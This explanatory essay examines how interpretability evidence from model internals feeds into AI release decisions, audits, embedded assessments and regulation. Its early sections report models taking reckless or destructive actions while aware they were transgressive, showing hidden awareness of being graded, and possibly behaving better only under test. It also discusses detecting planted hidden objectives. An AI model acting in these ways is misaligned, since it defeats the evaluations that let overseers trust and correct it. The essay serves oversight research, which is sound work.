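Companies usually release a model with a system card, which describes how they tested it. Anthropic's cards for its Mythos models include a section on "white-box" analyses, which examine the model's internals. For Claude Mythos Preview, the first of these models, Anthropic ran large-scale monitoring of activations in reinforcement learning transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, reports that the monitoring pipeline flagged transcripts using a 99th-percentile threshold. A threshold like this flags some transcripts from any model, so the number flagged means little until someone reads them.

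Later cards reported more specific findings. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability tools indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the same card that, in coding environments where exploiting the grader was a high risk, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes. This mostly affected how the model presented its work, for example by adding hedges, rather than the code itself. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

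For Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence connected this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

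cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a model that avoids blackmail only during tests could get the same score as one that merely words its answer more carefully. Anthropic could tell them apart by steering Mythos 5.2 away from recognising tests, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reporting how far the rate of misaligned behaviour rose. The 43% would be much more useful next to that figure.

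The methods in these accounts mostly use learned features, directions in activation space, and text generated from activations. Analysis of single neurons has not yet visibly contributed to a release decision.

### What has changed a release

Nobody appears to have published a case in which evidence from a model's internals stopped or delayed its release. The decisions that companies have explained were based on behaviour. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public because it could find unknown security flaws in nearly all important software. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after staff saw it fail in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI also reports in its system cards how well people can monitor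 a model's chain of thought, but this evidence comes from the text a model writes, not from its internals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 suggests that internal evidence carries little weight. The white-box section takes up about four of some 210 pages, in a chapter on how far to trust the rest of the alignment assessment. Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in hacking exercises rather than white-box findings.

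Even a clear finding about a model's internals would be several steps away from the final decision. One claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. The report gives four grounds for that claim, including experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment. The white-box work is only part of that assessment.

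Internal evidence has been more useful for repairing models. In the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic used it to find faulty training examples. To use such evidence in a release decision, a developer would need to write down a rule before running the test. For example, the rule could be that if steering a model away from recognising tests raises its rate of harmful actions by more than two percentage points, the developer delays the release until it knows why. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether the developer had followed the rule.

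Developers often don't set such rules clearly even for behavioural tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) mostly agrees with Anthropic's risk ratings for its November model but complains that they are "ultimately" based on "vibes". Scores on biology tests rose again, and he wants to know what score would have triggered the next threshold.

### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations whose staff will work inside the company. Three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, mainly study how models behave. The fourth is Goodfire, whose interpretability researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

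OpenAI describes the main aim of Goodfire's work for it as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on. To Mowshowitz this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

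Finding a fault while a model is still in training may do more good than reporting it afterwards, but people who help fix a model are not well placed to certify it. Once OpenAI has used Goodfire's tools to correct a problem, someone else should check the result, preferably with other tools.

Goodfire also has ties to two competing developers. Anthropic backs it, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. These ties make the rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols for the programme matter a good deal.

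### Recording a trillion-parameter model

Most of the neuron studies used models far smaller than those that companies now release. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026, describes what it took to record activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters.

The difficulty is that the software that runs such models quickly also makes their activations hard to collect. It spreads the model over eight processors (GPUs), mixes tokens from unrelated requests and cuts long documents into pieces. Goodfire modified one of these programs, SGLang, to work as follows:

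1. After a chosen layer has finished, the program copies the residual stream to a reserved area of the GPU's memory, and the model carries on without waiting.
2. A separate process moves the copy to the computer's main memory.
3. Another process works out which document and token each activation belongs to, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

The last step matters for an audit because a mistake there would attach activations to the wrong words and make any descriptions based on them wrong too.

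Goodfire recorded activations only while the model processed existing text, which is much faster than generating new text. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten could process 3 billion in about six hours. That is roughly 480 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. A simpler method on the same machines would have taken nearly a week.

Storage is more of a constraint. The 3 billion activations came from a single layer and took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so keeping activations from all of them would require around 2,000 terabytes. The amount for a single incident is manageable, since a transcript of 100,000 tokens would take about 67 gigabytes for all the layers. An investigator can feed a saved transcript back into the model as existing text, so it makes sense to keep the transcripts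 and the exact weights, and to record activations only when there is a question to answer.

Describing neurons at this scale would cost far more than recording their activations. In Kimi K2's published specification, 60 of the layers each have 384 experts plus a shared one, with 2,048 neurons per expert. That makes about 47 million neurons, or 95 million poles. At the prices Parkhamchuk and Payne paid per feature, describing every pole would cost between $37 million and $161 million. The estimate is rough because their features came from a small model, but at anything like that price, an outside auditor would need existing descriptions to work from.

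An auditor could instead test a random sample of the developer's descriptions. Testing 1,000 would cost at most about $1,700 at the same prices. If 90% of them were right, the auditor would know the accuracy of the full set to within about two percentage points. But a sample can easily miss something rare. If one description in 10,000 concealed a dangerous function, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

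The work also has to keep up with new versions. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, and companies test several snapshots of each model while they train it. A description of a neuron in one snapshot may be wrong for the next. If a developer trained the new version from the old one, it could rerun the old tests on the new weights and redo only the descriptions that fail. The developer would have to start over with a model trained from scratch, because neuron 2760 in the new model has no connection with neuron 2760 in the old one.

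Using a finished detector takes much less computing. Some probes add "near-zero latency", according to the Latent Space podcast notes, though the Beam probe slowed its model a little. The effort of preparing and checking the evidence matters more for a release decision.

### What outsiders can examine

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can record its activations, ablate its neurons and repeat someone else's experiment exactly, but explaining where a behaviour came from usually requires the training data as well. Ai2, a research institute, publishes its models together with their training data and code. Ai2 reports that Goodfire used them to predict changes in behaviour before a full training run, trace a loss of safety to individual training examples, and test ways to correct it.

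Outsiders can normally only send text to a closed model and receive text back, so they can test its behaviour but can't check a claim about a neuron. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise with a planted objective, the only team that failed to find it was the one with this kind of access. Even published test scores can be hard to repeat. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depended on internal test systems or on settings that customers can't use. It noted that other developers do the same, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google in some respects.

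Supervised access is a compromise whose value depends on its terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one such arrangement in unusual detail. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can read the models' full chains of thought, selected internal evaluations and many old transcripts. The list doesn't mention activations. Transluce accepts no payment, and it will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

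OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report. More seriously, Transluce may not publish results about models that are only in internal use. That restriction covers every model before its release, when an outside opinion could still affect the decision to release it. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see them, but the public would have to trust the committee.

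Other assessors have different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their training or their safeguards. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will choose its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Four months is a reasonable length for Apollo's study, though it is considerably longer than the interval between the last two Mythos models.

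Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

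To check claims about neurons, an auditor needs to run experiments more than it needs messages and interviews. A developer could run the auditor's code on its own machines and return only the measurements, so that the weights stay on those machines. The auditor could then ablate a neuron and see whether the result matches the developer's claim. The auditor would have to choose the neurons and the prompts, because a developer could choose ones that support its claim.

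### What the laws ask for

None of the main laws on frontier models appears to require a developer to explain a model's internal computation.

The EU AI Act comes closest to letting officials inspect the inside of a model themselves. Under Article 55, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act also requires technical documentation covering, for example, the architecture, training process and evaluation results. A company can supply all this without knowing how its model arrives at an answer. But Article 92 allows the European Commission to conduct its own evaluation of a model and to request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission could argue that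 this includes activations, though the Act doesn't mention them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Developers choose their own assessment methods. Anthropic uses outside testers under a single compliance framework that covers both this law and the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models.

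New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois goes further and is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", Morrison Foerster, July 2026). However, an auditor would not need to examine a model's internals to check whether a company had followed its own safety framework.

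Lawmakers would be unwise to require neuron descriptions now. Developers would have a reason to produce whatever descriptions scored well, and a description can score well while missing half of what a neuron does. A more modest rule would be easier to justify. Developers who use internal evidence to support a safety claim would have to disclose the method and let an approved auditor repeat a sample of the experiments. Developers could avoid this duty by not using internal evidence, so regulators might also have to say when behavioural tests alone are not enough.

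### A user's explanation and a safety audit

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects them, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. They can ask the organisation for a clear account of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", which is different from an explanation of the model's internal workings. The organisation is often only a customer of the company that built the model, so it may have no access to the activations.

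A list of neurons would also be of little use to the person asking. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar right under data protection law, in a case about an automated credit check, and ruled that just handing over a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. Barez makes the same point about doctors, who learn nothing useful from "neuron 4567 activated". In one of his examples, a patient has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The explanation shows that the model gave the flight almost no weight. A doctor can act on that, perhaps by checking for a blood clot (Barez's own suggestion is jet lag).

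Unlike an explanation for someone who has been refused a loan, a safety audit has to address what the model might do in situations nobody has seen, and it needs evidence about coverage. It can be written for specialists and include confidential details. Neuron-level work could help with both tasks. For the loan applicant, it could confirm that a plain-language reason matches what the model computed, but someone would still have to write the reason.

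### What an audit report should state

Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that covers an assessor's access and independence. An audit based on neurons also needs to state exactly what the auditor examined and how well the method works, or readers can't compare it with another audit. The published figures from Goodfire's neuron study are detailed enough to show what such a report might contain, although the study wasn't an audit.

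| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Most neurons have one main function, which a short description can capture |
| Decision it affects | None |
| Model version | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Unit studied | Single neurons in the experts, with strong activations grouped by function |
| Coverage | 320 of 4,096 expert neurons per layer on each token, for a 2.9% rise in prediction error; leaves out attention and the shared expert |
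| Tests passed | 95% accuracy in predicting which passages activate a neuron; simulated activations undo 73% of the restorable damage from ablation |
| Known failures | The 95% comes from comparisons with random text; some neurons have several functions; performance on malicious prompts is unknown |
| Who repeated the work | inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test and needed 12% of neurons when it included the shared expert; nobody has independently repeated the description tests |
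| Access and interests | Anyone can download the model; Goodfire sells interpretability |

The auditor's published report should include the results for the worst descriptions as well as the averages. For a closed model, it should also identify the exact snapshot and list the experiments that the developer refused to allow.

The claim in the first row is about how easy the model is to describe, but a regulator is more likely to want to know whether it has a hidden objective. A report of "none found" should include how often the same procedure finds a planted objective. With a natural language autoencoder, Anthropic's auditing agents found the planted motive in at most 15% of runs. Suppose a regulator starts with a 10% estimate that a model has a hidden objective, and the procedure never raises a false alarm. At a 15% detection rate, one run that finds nothing lowers that estimate only to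 8.6%. Ten independent runs with the same result lower it to about 2%, provided that a real objective is as easy to find as the planted one.
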